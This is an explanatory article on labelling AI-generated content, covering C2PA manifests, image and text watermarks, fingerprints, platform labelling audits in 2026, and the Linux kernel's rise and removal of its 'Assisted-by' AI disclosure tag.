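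That protection has a gap, because a later signer may redact the entry that cites an ingredient. If nothing else in the file refers to the ingredient's manifest, the whole manifest is removed too, including its list of actions. A reader would see that an ingredient entry was missing, but not that the removed manifest named an AI generator.

Few tools support redaction well. For now, IPTC advises news publishers to use "clean slate stamping", which means removing every earlier manifest and writing a new one that contains only what the publisher is willing to vouch for. This makes sense for a photographer in a war zone. In the roof example, it would also delete the generator's signed statement, and readers would learn about the AI only if the newspaper repeated that statement in its own manifest.

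IPTC also quotes Paul Reinitz, a consultant formerly at Getty Images, who argues that nobody can have "both complete anonymity and verified authenticity". As a compromise, he suggests that a source prove their identity privately to a news organisation, which then signs in public. This works only for people a news organisation is willing to help. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that C2PA acknowledges, in its own study of possible harms, that redacted information may remain accessible and that governments could misuse the system.

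Supporters of the standard disagree about what people should conclude when a picture has no credentials. IPTC hopes that missing credentials will one day be enough to suggest that content might not be trustworthy. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), written with the agency's Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, warns against automatically trusting such media less, since people may leave credentials out for privacy or technical reasons. The agencies have the stronger argument as long as most genuine pictures lack credentials. If IPTC's hope came true, people would suspect forgery even when a protester had removed the credentials for safety.

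### Signed records in plain text

A PDF claims letter can hold a manifest much as a picture does. Text pasted into an email or a chat window has no file around it, so version 2.3 of the standard places the manifest in the text itself as invisible characters. Unicode, the system that gives every written character a number, includes 256 invisible "variation selectors", which normally determine which version of the preceding character appears. A byte also has 256 possible values, so software can write a manifest using one selector for each byte.

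The result survives copying and pasting, but a manifest of 5,000 bytes would add 5,000 invisible characters to a letter that might have only 2,000 visible ones. The manifest also works only for the complete text. If the claimant copies a single paragraph into a complaint, the hash no longer matches, and checking software must reject the manifest.

In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a background paper for Unicode's technical committee, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that this use of variation selectors breaks the Unicode standard's rules. They accept, however, that C2PA's placement of the characters is unlikely to interfere with searching or display. The documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library that implements the method, advises using it only when no other method is feasible. Program code and web markup can instead hold the manifest in a visible block with fixed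 opening and closing lines, as *c2pa_structured_text* does.

### Watermarks in images

A watermark is part of the content, so deleting the metadata doesn't remove it. The mark can be invisible to people but easy for software to detect. In a simple version, the picture has 512 by 512 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. The generator uses a secret key to divide the pixels at random into two equal groups, then brightens every pixel in one group by one level and darkens every pixel in the other by one level.

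In an unmarked picture, the two groups have nearly the same average brightness because the division is random. If pixel brightness has a standard deviation of 50 levels, the two averages typically differ by about 0.2 by chance. The watermark produces a difference of 2, ten times as large. Someone without the key can't check for this difference because they don't know which pixels to compare.

Cropping or rotating the picture would defeat this version by moving pixels out of place. Google's SynthID instead uses neural networks trained to add and find patterns that can withstand common edits. IPTC reports that watermarks can survive cropping, colour changes, rotation and screenshots, but that all current methods sometimes miss a mark or find one that isn't there.

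Most watermarking systems are proprietary, because publishing the method lets other people work out how to remove the mark. The owner therefore controls who can run the detector. Adobe has published its TrustMark system, but IPTC recommends it only for protecting against accidental loss of metadata, because anyone determined to remove the mark can do so.

### Watermarks in text

Text can carry a mark in its choice of words, because a language model usually has several reasonable options for the next one. The model gives each possible word a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. (Models actually work with tokens, which can be parts of words.) In 2023, researchers at the University of Maryland published a well-known method for marking text this way. The software uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half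 and a "red" half, with a different division after each word. It then makes green words slightly more likely.

Someone who doesn't know the key will use green words about half the time. A detector with the key recomputes the division at each position and counts the green words, without needing the model. In n words of unmarked text, the average count is n/2, with a standard deviation of √n/2. If a share p of the words is green, the count is (2p − 1)√n standard deviations above what chance would give.

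Suppose the watermark raises the green share to 65%:

| Passage | Words | Green words | Chance of at least this many in unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched draft | 200 | 130 | About 1 in 70,000 |
| Same draft after a person rewrites half | 200 | 115 | About 1 in 50 |
| One sentence | 20 | 13 | About 1 in 8 |

The single sentence has the same share of green words as the full draft, but 13 out of 20 could easily happen by chance. In the second case, about 50 of the 100 rewritten words are green, which lowers the overall share. A detector that used a chance of 1 in 50 as its threshold would wrongly flag about 20,000 of every million letters that people wrote themselves.

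Scattered edits damage the watermark more than rewriting one solid block does. Each division depends on the previous word, so changing a word also spoils the test for the word after it. Replacing every second word would therefore remove the whole watermark.

The method also needs the model to have a choice of words. When a model quotes an exclusion clause exactly or gives a policy number, only one continuation is right, so the key can't influence the wording. A short claims letter that quotes the policy and that an employee has edited is close to the worst case. SynthID's text version chooses words through a series of knockout rounds between candidates, but it also needs enough text and enough choice.

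A strong result shows that much of a passage probably came from a model using that key, but not whether anyone checked the passage. A weak result shows very little, because the text might have come from another company's model, or from the same model and then been thoroughly rewritten.

### Fingerprints and logs

A fingerprint leaves the content unchanged. The provider calculates and stores a short description of each output, then compares later items with the stored descriptions. A fingerprint is supposed to stay nearly the same after small changes to a picture, unlike a cryptographic hash, which changes completely if a single pixel changes.

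One simple method shrinks a picture to a grid of 9 by 8 grey squares and records whether each square is brighter than its right-hand neighbour, which gives 64 yes-or-no answers. Brightening the roof picture slightly might change two or three of them, whereas two unrelated pictures differ in about 32. If the provider counts up to 10 differences as a match, the chance that two unrelated pictures match is about 1 in 100 million, treating the answers as independent coin tosses. A search through a billion stored pictures would still produce about ten false matches. Real pictures would produce more, since many have a bright sky above a dark foreground.

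A provider can also log its model's outputs. Logs work better than watermarks for short texts, because a search can find one distinctive sentence of a claims letter even after an employee has rewritten the others. Searching for "We are sorry to hear about the damage to your home" reveals little about a letter's origin, because thousands of people and models have written that sentence independently. A match shows that the provider's model produced those words at some time, and anyone relying on it has to trust the provider to keep and search the log honestly.

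To do this, the company must keep what its customers generate, which in the insurance case includes claimants' names, addresses and losses. Storing hashes of short phrases instead of whole letters exposes less of this information, but a phrase then won't match if even one word in it has changed.

### From a watermark back to a lost manifest

Many websites and programs strip out metadata, including the manifest. A watermark holds far less information than a manifest, but it can hold an identifier that leads back to one. C2PA calls this a soft binding and calls the hash a hard binding. For the roof picture, the generator would store a copy of the manifest in an online database and hide the identifier in the pixels. If a reader took a screenshot, a checking tool could read the identifier and fetch the stored copy. A fingerprint can also lead back to the manifest by finding the original picture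 in the database.

The recovered manifest describes the original picture, not the screenshot. Its hash won't match the new file, so the reader can't tell whether someone has since painted out a chimney. The watermark may also lead to the wrong manifest if the detector makes an error or someone has copied the mark from another image. IPTC suggests storing a small version of the original with the manifest so that people can compare it with the image they have.

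Finding the right database is awkward too, because each watermarking company has its own. Checking tools are supposed to query every system on C2PA's approved list. IPTC describes a possible shortcut in which a picture also has a simple public watermark that identifies which proprietary system to query. C2PA's guidance for developers includes this idea, but its standard does not yet.

### Who uses these methods

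By July 2026, OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft were embedding Content Credentials in AI-generated content, according to IPTC, and Samsung was adding them to pictures edited with AI on its Galaxy S25 phone. C2PA had more than 400 members, not counting its steering committee. Eighteen months earlier, the NSA had counted just over 200 in total.

Google's Gemini puts both Content Credentials and a SynthID watermark in the images it generates, a combination the EU's code of practice also recommends. OpenAI has announced that it will do the same. Massin lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA as further partners in Google's effort to spread SynthID. Sharing one system gives people fewer detectors to try, but a reliable way of removing SynthID could then work on several companies' output at once.

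Methods for marking text are less developed than those for pictures and video. In January 2025, the NSA and its partners described text as the least tested medium for Content Credentials, and the products that IPTC lists as publicly available mostly handle pictures and video. Some companies would prefer to leave plain text unmarked. Constable and Hadley reported in January 2026 that Microsoft, at least, would argue in the talks on the EU code that the marking rules should not apply to plain text.

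## Does the record reach the person at the end of the chain?

Most people come across AI-generated pictures on a social network or news site, after several other companies' software has handled them. They see a label only if the generator wrote a record, every later program kept it, and the site reads it and displays a label. In tests, at least one of these steps often fails, even with pictures from companies that support labelling.

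### Labels on five social networks

Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026) reports the most direct kind of test. Over a few weeks, a reporter for Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label synthetic content. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the AI content, YouTube about half, and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%.

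Every item was AI-made, so every missing label was an error. For the same reason, the test can't show how often platforms put an AI label on a genuine photograph. The test was also fairly easy, because all three generators belong to companies that back the industry's labelling effort. Platforms would have less information about a picture from Midjourney, a popular image generator that attaches no manifest, according to *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next* (Katz, 2026).

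Indicator's earlier audit, in October 2025, covered 516 posts on the same five platforms, which labelled 169 of them, about 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, and Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings. By March, every platform except Instagram had improved. Some of the improvement probably came from the generators, because Google had started attaching C2PA records more consistently.

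Both audits looked at ordinary posts. Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* reports that Meta made AI disclosure automatic for ads on Facebook and Instagram in June 2026, and scans ads for content made with other companies' tools as well as its own.

### One fact, two places in the file

LinkedIn and Pinterest both scored 67%, but they missed content from different companies. IPTC (2026) broke down the March results by generator and found that LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but not Meta's content, while Pinterest recognised OpenAI's and Meta's content but not Google's. If the reporter used the three companies' tools about equally, a platform that recognised everything from two of them and nothing from the third would score 67%.

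This happens because companies write the "digital source type" value in different places. OpenAI and Google put it inside a signed C2PA manifest, while Meta AI puts it in the IPTC field of the picture's ordinary metadata. Software that checks only one of these places misses a value stored in the other.

| Platform | AI content labelled, March 2026 | Where its software seems to look | Results by generator |
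|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA manifest only | Caught all of OpenAI's and Google's, missed Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | Both places | Caught OpenAI's and Meta's, missed Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | Not in the plain field | Caught all of OpenAI's, missed Meta's images |
| TikTok | About 33% | Not in the plain field | Missed Meta's images |
| Instagram | 14% | Plain field only | Caught some of Meta's images |

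Pinterest looks in both places but still misses Google's pictures, because OpenAI and Google use different versions of the C2PA standard and Pinterest's software can't interpret Google's more complex statements. Instagram's result is harder to excuse. It labeled 15 of its 105 images. If a third of the 105 came from tools made by Meta, its parent company, Instagram missed at least 20 of those 35. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but Indicator found that the company did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to pictures from its meta.ai site.

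IPTC recommends that every generator write the value in both places. That would take little work, and if Meta had done it, LinkedIn could have caught the pictures it missed. But there is an argument against encouraging platforms to rely on the plain field. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026), a Microsoft report, warns that platforms that display unsigned metadata will sometimes pass on manipulated information. Someone wanting to discredit a genuine photograph of police violence could type "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" into the field and let the platform add the AI label.

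The two positions are compatible if platforms treat the signed and plain values differently. A generator can write both, and a platform can rely on the signed value where it exists and present the plain one as weaker evidence. Young and colleagues accept showing less reliable results if viewers can clearly tell them apart from reliable ones. The plain field is much better than nothing for most holiday pictures and advertisements, where nobody has a reason to forge an AI label.

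### Where records disappear

The roof picture from the storm story could lose its record at almost any point after the designer exports it. Social networks usually recompress uploaded pictures to save space, and the software that writes the new file often leaves out the metadata. Converting a picture to another format can also remove the metadata. Katz calls this stripping the most common way Content Credentials fail. Even if the manifest survives recompression, its hash no longer matches the picture.

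News sites have a similar problem with content delivery networks, companies that keep copies of a site's files close to its readers and often resize pictures automatically. A publisher might keep the manifest in its own system and never notice that the delivery network drops it. Even IPTC accepts that publishers may want to strip metadata from small images to make them load faster.

A screenshot loses the record because it is a new file made from what was on the screen. Young and colleagues note that a person can also copy AI-generated pixels into another picture without the AI edit appearing in that picture's record. The hole in the roof could then appear in a file whose manifest lists only a photograph and some editing.

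Text is even easier to separate from its record. If the insurance employee copies a draft from a signed document into an email, the document's manifest is not copied with it, and a watermark in the wording would be hard to detect in a short, edited letter. The claimant would probably receive no usable mark, even if the vendor had added one to every draft.

A platform can also receive an intact record that AI made a picture and not show it to users. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but that "it is sometimes used for internal purposes and not displayed to users."

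Platforms that show any of the record usually show much less than they have. The roof picture's manifests list each change separately, but a label saying "AI" would look the same if a designer had only used an AI tool to remove a speck of dust. Young and colleagues suggest showing viewers which part of a picture changed and letting them download the whole manifest. Platforms could do this on a page linked from the icon, since the icon itself has no room for it in a crowded feed.

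Fixing one program does little for the rest of the chain. Tech Policy Press' *What it now takes to establish a fact* reports that participants at a June 2026 event found C2PA difficult to implement because it affects every step of the process. *Digital Provenance*, a review of the technology by the consultancy Rubinlake, cites a test from the same month in which only three of nine major platforms accepted signed files automatically. The obstacles at the other six were file-transfer limits, moderation procedures and old publishing systems that strip metadata.

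### Getting a lost record back

A watermark or a fingerprint can lead back to a stored copy of a lost manifest. To find out how far people could rely on this, Young and colleagues listed 60 combinations of results that a checking tool might get from a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint. Only 20 justified high confidence. In those, either the file still has a valid manifest whose hash matches, or its watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches.

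A picture that a social network has recompressed fits neither, because recompression changes its hash. The report recommends that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results and keep the others for investigators. A reader who checked the recompressed roof picture might therefore see no result, although the watermark was readable and led to the right manifest.

This caution makes sense for checking whether the picture is exactly what the generator produced. But the newspaper's reader mainly wants to know whether AI made the damaged roof, and a good watermark can show that without an exact match. Young and colleagues themselves say that robust watermarks can reliably convey that content is AI-generated, as long as security doesn't depend on it. A cautious message such as "an AI tool probably made an earlier version of this picture" would be more useful than no message.

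The reader would also need to find a detector that works. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found six, and fooled five of them.

### Photographs on news sites

News publishers have more reason than most companies to keep records of where pictures came from. IPTC checks for these records through Metawatch, a monthly crawl of news sites around the world. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports that 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) had a C2PA manifest in the run of 1 July 2026. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) reports that by the run of 1 November the share had risen to 0.54%, or about 40 of 7,350 images from 477 publishers.

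These percentages measure how often someone who checks a news picture is likely to find a manifest, which is almost never. They don't measure how many AI pictures keep their marks. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) explains that the crawler takes up to 20 recent articles from each publisher on a chosen list and downloads each article's lead image. Many of these images are presumably ordinary photographs from cameras that don't sign anything. IPTC can't easily tell from the published file alone whether a publisher's systems stripped the metadata or nobody ever embedded it. Some sites may also serve different files to a crawler than to readers.

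Even the 15 manifests from July were an odd collection. Four came from IPTC's own website. OpenAI signed six, more than anyone else, Adobe and Canva signed five between them, and no camera maker signed any. Thirteen were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one belonged to an image that had changed after signing, which typically happens when a delivery network recompresses a file.

The absence of older kinds of metadata is better evidence of stripping, because news agencies have long trained their staff to embed captions and credits. In November, 9.9% of the images had any IPTC field, and the crawler found none at 377 of the 477 publishers. A 2018 study by the company IMATAG found no embedded metadata in 80% of editorial images, and Metawatch found none in 89.3% in September 2026. The two studies sampled images differently, so the rise is uncertain, but there is no sign of a general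 improvement.

Individual newsrooms have changed a great deal. IMATAG found credits on none of USA Today's images in 2019, and Metawatch found them on 95% in its September run. The Washington Post fell from 31% to zero over the same period. USA Today's result suggests a publisher can solve much of the problem by changing how its own systems handle images. But few are doing so. Over four runs in 2026, IPTC counted nine publishers that began to carry metadata and eighteen that stopped.

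### Small losses add up

Suppose the roof picture passes through a photo editor, a publishing system, a social network's upload process and the software that displays labels. If each step independently has an 80% chance of keeping or showing the record, the reader has about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of seeing a label.

A company that keeps 80% of records might consider its system fairly good, but after four such companies in a row, only about 41% of the records would be left. Making one of the four steps perfect would raise this only to about 51%. For nine readers in ten to see the label, every step would have to work about 97% of the time.

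Real chains are less random than this. LinkedIn recognised all of OpenAI's pictures and missed Meta's, so a picture's chance of being recognised depended mostly on which tool made it. This makes the problem easier to fix, because adding support for one more field can make a whole class of pictures recognisable. It also means a single platform that strips everything reduces the chance to zero, however well the other three steps work.

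The research organisation RAND has warned about this kind of gap between a tool and the system around it. *The Case for and Against AI Watermarking* (Heitzenrater, 2024) argued that watermarking may work against the security and trust it is supposed to create unless people treat it as a systems problem. Rubinlake cites a later RAND commentary, *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, as a warning against promising more security than provenance tools can deliver. The full title of *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) says that the C2PA specifications "fall short", and Rubinlake summarises the paper's formal analysis as finding that the standard does not meet its own security goals. If that finding is right, preserving more manifests would solve only part of the problem.

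### What a missing label can tell a reader

In a second illustration, AI made 50 of 100 images, and 40% of those 50 still carry their AI mark. That leaves 80 unmarked images, of which 30 are AI-made and 50 are genuine. The chance that an unmarked image is AI-made is therefore 30 in 80, or 37.5%, compared with 50% before the reader checks for a mark.

More generally, if a is the share of images that AI made and k is the share of those that keep their mark, the chance that an unmarked image is AI-made is a(1 − k) / (1 − ak). This assumes that no genuine image carries an AI mark. The table uses the best and worst labelling rates from Indicator's March audit, along with 40% and a hypothetical 95%.

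| Share of AI images that keep a visible mark | Chance an unmarked image is AI-made, if half of all images are | The same chance, if a tenth of all images are |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (Instagram's rate) | 46% | 8.7% |
| 40% | 37.5% | 6.3% |
| 67% (LinkedIn's and Pinterest's rate) | 25% | 3.5% |
| 95% | 4.8% | 0.6% |

A missing label is always some evidence that an image is genuine, but Instagram labels so few AI images that the absence of a label barely changes the odds. Users would learn more from knowing how common AI images are in the part of the site they are viewing than from looking for labels.

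Averages are also a poor guide to the pictures that matter most. A person who makes a fake photograph of a politician will remove the mark or choose a generator that doesn't add one. For such pictures k is close to zero, so a missing mark gives the reader almost no evidence about whether the picture is real. A missing mark is better evidence about a decorative picture on a recipe blog than about a shocking picture the night before an election.

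A reader also should not treat a picture as suspicious just because it is unmarked. In the first example, an unmarked picture was more likely to be genuine than an average one. This could change if cameras routinely signed their photographs. Suppose half of all images are AI-made, and 40% of AI images and 60% of genuine photographs reach the reader with a manifest. Of 100 images, 30 AI images and 20 genuine ones would have no manifest, so an image without one would have a 60% chance of being AI-made.

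Katz, who works for a company that builds provenance software, welcomes this prospect, and so does IPTC. But the 20 genuine photographs without a manifest could include evidence of human rights abuses. Young and colleagues note that people who record such abuses may not have access to provenance tools. World Privacy Forum warns that missing C2PA data can already count against a picture in systems that use the standard to judge trustworthiness.

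A missing record is stronger evidence when there is a specific reason to expect one. Katz writes that in court a missing manifest "proves little by itself", but a judge may reasonably ask why a party who could have signed a recording didn't. Readers could reason the same way about a newspaper that signed every photograph its staff took and whose website preserved the signatures. A supposed staff photograph without a signature would then deserve a second look, if the reader found it on the newspaper's own site and not as a screenshot on Instagram.

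The claimant with the damaged roof has no such expectation. If the insurer drafts 95% of its letters with AI and any mark is lost when a letter is moved into an email, an unmarked letter has a 95% chance of being AI-drafted, the same as before the claimant checked for a mark.

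## Should code written with AI be labelled?

Code is easier to label than a claims letter, which can lose its record as soon as someone pastes it into an email. Programmers already keep a history of who changed each line, when and why, and people who copy a project usually copy its history too. The EU's marking rules leave out source code, so software projects set their own rules. The developers of Linux required a label for AI help in the project's history for about half of 2026, then dropped the requirement.

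### How a change gets into Linux

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system that runs most web servers and every Android phone. A developer who wants to change it emails a patch, which lists the lines to add and remove, to the maintainer responsible for that part of the kernel. The maintainer reads the patch, asks questions, and accepts or rejects it. An accepted patch becomes a commit, a permanent entry in the project's history with a message explaining the change. The message ends with structured lines called trailers or tags. Here is an invented example in the format the kernel used in spring 2026:

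```
camera: free the buffer when the device is unplugged

The driver kept the buffer after a disconnect, so memory
ran out if the user plugged the camera in repeatedly.

Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
Signed-off-by: Jane Doe
```

The sign-off is required. By signing off, Jane Doe certifies that she has the right to submit the code under the kernel's licence, and she takes responsibility for it. The "Assisted-by" line lists the AI tool, the model and two programs that search code for errors.

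Developers who send several related patches introduce them with a cover letter. Reviewers read it, and it stays in the mailing list's archive, but it doesn't normally become part of the commit history. Much of the argument about AI in Linux has been over whether to disclose its use in the cover letter or in the commit history.

### The patch that Rostedt accepted

In June 2025, the Linux kernel developer Sasha Levin told a conference about using a large language model (LLM) to write a patch. Steven Rostedt, the maintainer who had accepted the patch, was surprised to learn of the AI's role from a news article. Rostedt later wrote that if he had known, he would have looked more closely and found a very minor mistake.

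The following month, David Alan Gilbert proposed in *(AI?) Tool disclosure tag* (2025) that any patch with a substantial machine-generated part should carry a line such as "Generated-by: Example Tool 2.3", with the prompt included where possible. Gilbert noted that some people worry about the copyright status of AI output and want to be able to trace it. If one tool tended to miss a certain kind of check, a tag would also let developers find its other patches. Gilbert added that having to declare AI use might push people to admit it to themselves and check the output, and that the makers of good tools deserve credit.

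Konstantin Ryabitsev objected that the kernel project had long accepted automatically formatted code and generated tests without asking for a label. Readers also learn little from a tool's name about how someone used it. Ryabitsev preferred a sentence in the cover letter, and gave a mock example in which the developer had "heavily modified" the AI's work to remove the parts that went wrong. Kees Cook, another kernel developer, asked what software would ever read the label.

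Levin also challenged the proposal by asking where AI help begins. Some code checkers suggest a correction along with a warning and will insert it if asked. An autocomplete tool might finish a variable name or write a whole function from a comment. Gilbert replied, "Fuzzy isn't it!" Rostedt suggested that developers credit an AI tool wherever they would have credited a colleague for the same help. That rule is easy to apply to a function the AI wrote, but it leaves developers to decide whether to credit a tool that finished a line for them, which is probably right.

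Laurent Pinchart pointed out that the copyright position is fairly clear for code from older, deterministic generators, which always give the same output for the same input, but less clear for code from an LLM, which may reproduce somebody else's code. This difference is unrelated to how much the tools contribute.

Corbet (2025) reports in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* that by August most participants favoured recording AI use in the patch itself. Cook had come to think a tag would help if developers ever needed to find everything a particular tool had produced. Jakub Kicinski still disagreed, arguing that the information was "only relevant during the review" and that putting it in the permanent history was free advertising.

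### "Just a tool"

In January 2026, while Linux developers were still discussing written guidelines, Lorenzo Stoakes complained that calling LLMs "just another tool" ignored the threat of AI slop, poor material generated in bulk. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and makes the final decisions about it, disagreed. In a reply on *Provide guidelines for tool-generated content*, Torvalds (2026) wrote that people who send slop won't label it, so a rule about labels can't stop them. He wrote that "the documentation is for good actors" and should take no position on whether AI will ruin programming or transform it.

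This is right about slop, but a label can still be useful. Levin had described the AI-written patch at a conference and would presumably have filled in a tag if the kernel had had one. Rostedt would then have reviewed the patch more carefully. A disclosure rule can improve the review of honest people's work even if dishonest people ignore it.

The policy that shipped with Linux 7.0 in April followed from a discussion at the 2025 Maintainers Summit, where Levin promised to write down the consensus but did not promise to enforce it. Torvalds doubted that a special tag was necessary and suggested using the body of the commit message instead, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* nevertheless asked for an "Assisted-by" tag with the agent's name and the model's version. It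 forbade AI agents to add a sign-off, because only a human can legally certify one. The person submitting the patch had to review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complied with the licence, and take full responsibility for it.

Many contributors had never heard of the tag. The main guide to submitting patches didn't mention it until Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation and edits the news site LWN, proposed adding a short notice.

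### Why the tag went

On 1 July 2026, in *simplify attribution* (Brauner, 2026), Christian Brauner questioned why kernel contributors should name the model that helped them. Brauner complained that the commit history had become a "free advertising platform" for AI companies, and that few people outside the core group used the disclosure tag anyway. Brauner would have preferred to abolish disclosure altogether, but proposed "Assisted-by: LLM", with no model name, as a compromise.

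Corbet (2026) replied the same day with two reasons for naming models, recalled from the earlier discussions. Developers could find the commits a model might have affected if a court ruled against it on copyright, or if it proved prone to a certain kind of security flaw. Corbet would not guess whether the labels would ever prove useful for either purpose, and added that the project should either enforce the rule or drop it.

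In an email quoted by Carvalho Chehab (2026), Theodore Ts'o noted another difficulty, which was that some developers at AI companies might be using unreleased products whose names were still secret, and so could not comply without revealing those names.

In an exchange quoted by Burkov (2026), Jeff Layton wanted to remove the tag completely because its "signal to noise ratio" was low. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, answered, "No, please do not do this." He said the tag was already useful for many patches in his areas. Another participant did not care about statistics but wanted a signal to help decide how to review a patch. Someone replied that a cover letter could provide this with more nuance.

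Three weeks later, Corbet circulated his revised version of Brauner's patch (2026) for comment and reported that at least one maintainer was deleting "Assisted-by" tags from patches before accepting them. A contributor could therefore follow the rule and the history would still contain no record of the AI's involvement. Corbet asked whether removing the model names would be enough to stop the deletions.

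Ryabitsev suggested recording what the AI had done, as in "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]". This was probably the most useful of the proposed formats for a reviewer. If the same AI wrote a function and its tests, the tests may share the function's mistake, so a reviewer would want to write another test, but couldn't tell this from a model's name. Ryabitsev did not press to include this detail in that version, and by August the format in the Linux kernel documentation was only "Assisted-by: LLM", with the optional names of other analysis tools.

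The shorter tag removed the advertising and solved Ts'o's problem, but it gave up both uses Corbet had listed. Nobody can search for the commits of one suspect model if every commit is tagged "LLM". Its only remaining use was to show reviewers that AI had helped, and that doesn't require keeping the tag in the history forever.

Levin made that argument in October. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that many contributors did not know about the tag and others left it out on purpose, so maintainers could not rely on it. Kroah-Hartman had come to support removing the tag. Pinchart objected that the project still needed clear expectations, even if some people ignored them.

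In his reply to Pinchart, Torvalds scorned rules against using tools and sarcastically suggested that the project also ban compilers, so that programmers would have to prove they understood their programs by writing assembly code. This is a good argument against banning AI, but the tag did not ban it. The comparison also does not address Pinchart's point about copyright from the year before, since nobody worries that a compiler will insert another company's copyrighted code.

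Reports from that week differ on whether the change was final. On 15 October, *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) described it as decided, but Linuxiac cautioned the next day that nobody had merged it yet. By 5 November, the Linux kernel documentation no longer contained the tag or the section on attribution.

| Date | Wording | What the commit history shows |
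|---|---|---|
| July 2025 (proposed) | "Generated-by:" with tool and version, plus the prompt where possible | Which tool, and perhaps how the developer used it |
| April 2026 | "Assisted-by:" with agent and model version | Which model |
| August 2026 | "Assisted-by: LLM" | That some model helped |
| November 2026 | No tag | Only what the developer chooses to write |

A companion document in the Linux kernel documentation, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, still tells contributors to be open about where their content came from. It suggests naming the tools, saying which parts they affected, describing the tests and including the prompts if just a few produced most of the code. Spelling corrections and simple autocompletion don't need to be disclosed. Linuxiac reports that removing the tag leaves these guidelines unchanged.

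They mention both cover letters and commit messages as places for the information. However, according to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), developers at the October discussion agreed that it need not go into the commit message and suggested the cover letter. So after trying the alternative, the project largely accepted Ryabitsev's position of July 2025.

### What the tag counts can tell us

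Corbet counted 706 tagged commits in the first test release of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. Levin found tags on about 10% of the 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3 up to its seventh test release, or about 1,850. The share doubled within months, but the counts don't show whether more developers were using AI or more were disclosing it. The tag also became shorter and less embarrassing between the two counts.

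In September, Torvalds half-jokingly blamed AI for the unusual size of a Linux 7.3 test release. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, pointed out that the kernel already had a tag for AI-assisted commits, which could be used to check whether he was right. Counting the tagged commits would have given a minimum at best, because an unknown number of untagged commits were also AI-assisted.

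As with unlabelled pictures, a missing tag means little if many AI-assisted commits lack one. If AI helped with 40 of every 100 commits in 7.3 and only 10 of those 40 had a tag, 30 of the 90 untagged commits would be AI-assisted. A tag is still good evidence of AI help, because developers have little reason to claim it falsely. Levin's objection is therefore stronger against using the tags to count or trace AI code than against Kroah-Hartman's original use, which was to notice the tags that do appear.

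Incomplete tagging would also distort the obvious study, a comparison of bug rates in tagged and untagged commits. Suppose again that AI helped with 40 of every 100 commits, and that 10 of those 40 are tagged. Suppose also that 3% of human-written commits cause a bug, compared with 6% of AI-assisted commits when contributors hide the AI and 4% when they disclose it, because honest contributors also check more carefully. The tagged commits then have a bug rate of 4%. Among the 90 untagged commits, the 60 human-written ones have 1.8 expected bugs and the 30 hidden AI ones have another 1.8, so their combined rate is also 4%. The study would find no difference, even though AI-assisted commits caused bugs more often than human-written ones whether or not the AI was disclosed.

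The kernel's evidence on whether a label improves code review is mostly testimony. Rostedt said in hindsight that a label would have led him to catch a mistake, but it was a single minor one. Kroah-Hartman called the tag useful in July and supported its removal in October. A proper test would give reviewers a set of patches with known bugs, show the tag to a random half of the reviewers, and compare how long each group spent, what they accepted and which bugs they found. It should include human-written patches, because reviewers who spend more time on tagged patches may spend less on the rest and miss more human mistakes, even if they catch more of the AI's.

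Disclosure can also disadvantage the contributor. The kernel's guidelines let a maintainer treat a tool-generated patch like any other, demand more tests, review it after other patches or reject it. A developer who doesn't disclose AI use avoids this treatment, so maintainers who penalise disclosure too readily will soon see less of it. Undisclosed use is also difficult to prove. A participant in the July debate observed that people can deny using AI, and that even a patch with every sign of it is not definite proof. This person suspected that undisclosed use had already occurred in the memory management team.

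### When software writes the credit

If people forget to add a label or prefer not to, the coding tool could add it for them. The tool has better information than a maintainer because it can log which lines its model generated. Microsoft tried this in spring 2026 with VS Code, its widely used code editor, but handled it badly.

VS Code can add the line "Co-authored-by: Copilot", which names Microsoft's AI coding assistant, to a programmer's commit messages. Reports give different dates for when this began because they describe different changes. TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'* traces the problem to March, but that was when Microsoft introduced the setting, switched off. A product manager then proposed switching it on by default, and a colleague, Dmitriy Vasyura, merged the change on 16 April. It reached users on 22 April, according to *VS Code changes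 default for Copilot co-author attribution in commit messages*, a notice posted from Vasyura's account, dmitrivMS.

| Version | Release | Default setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.110 | March 2026 | Off |
| 1.117 | 22 April | Credit Copilot for any AI-generated code, including completions |
| 1.118 | 29 April | Credit Copilot only for code from its chat or agent |
| 1.119 | From 6 May | Off |

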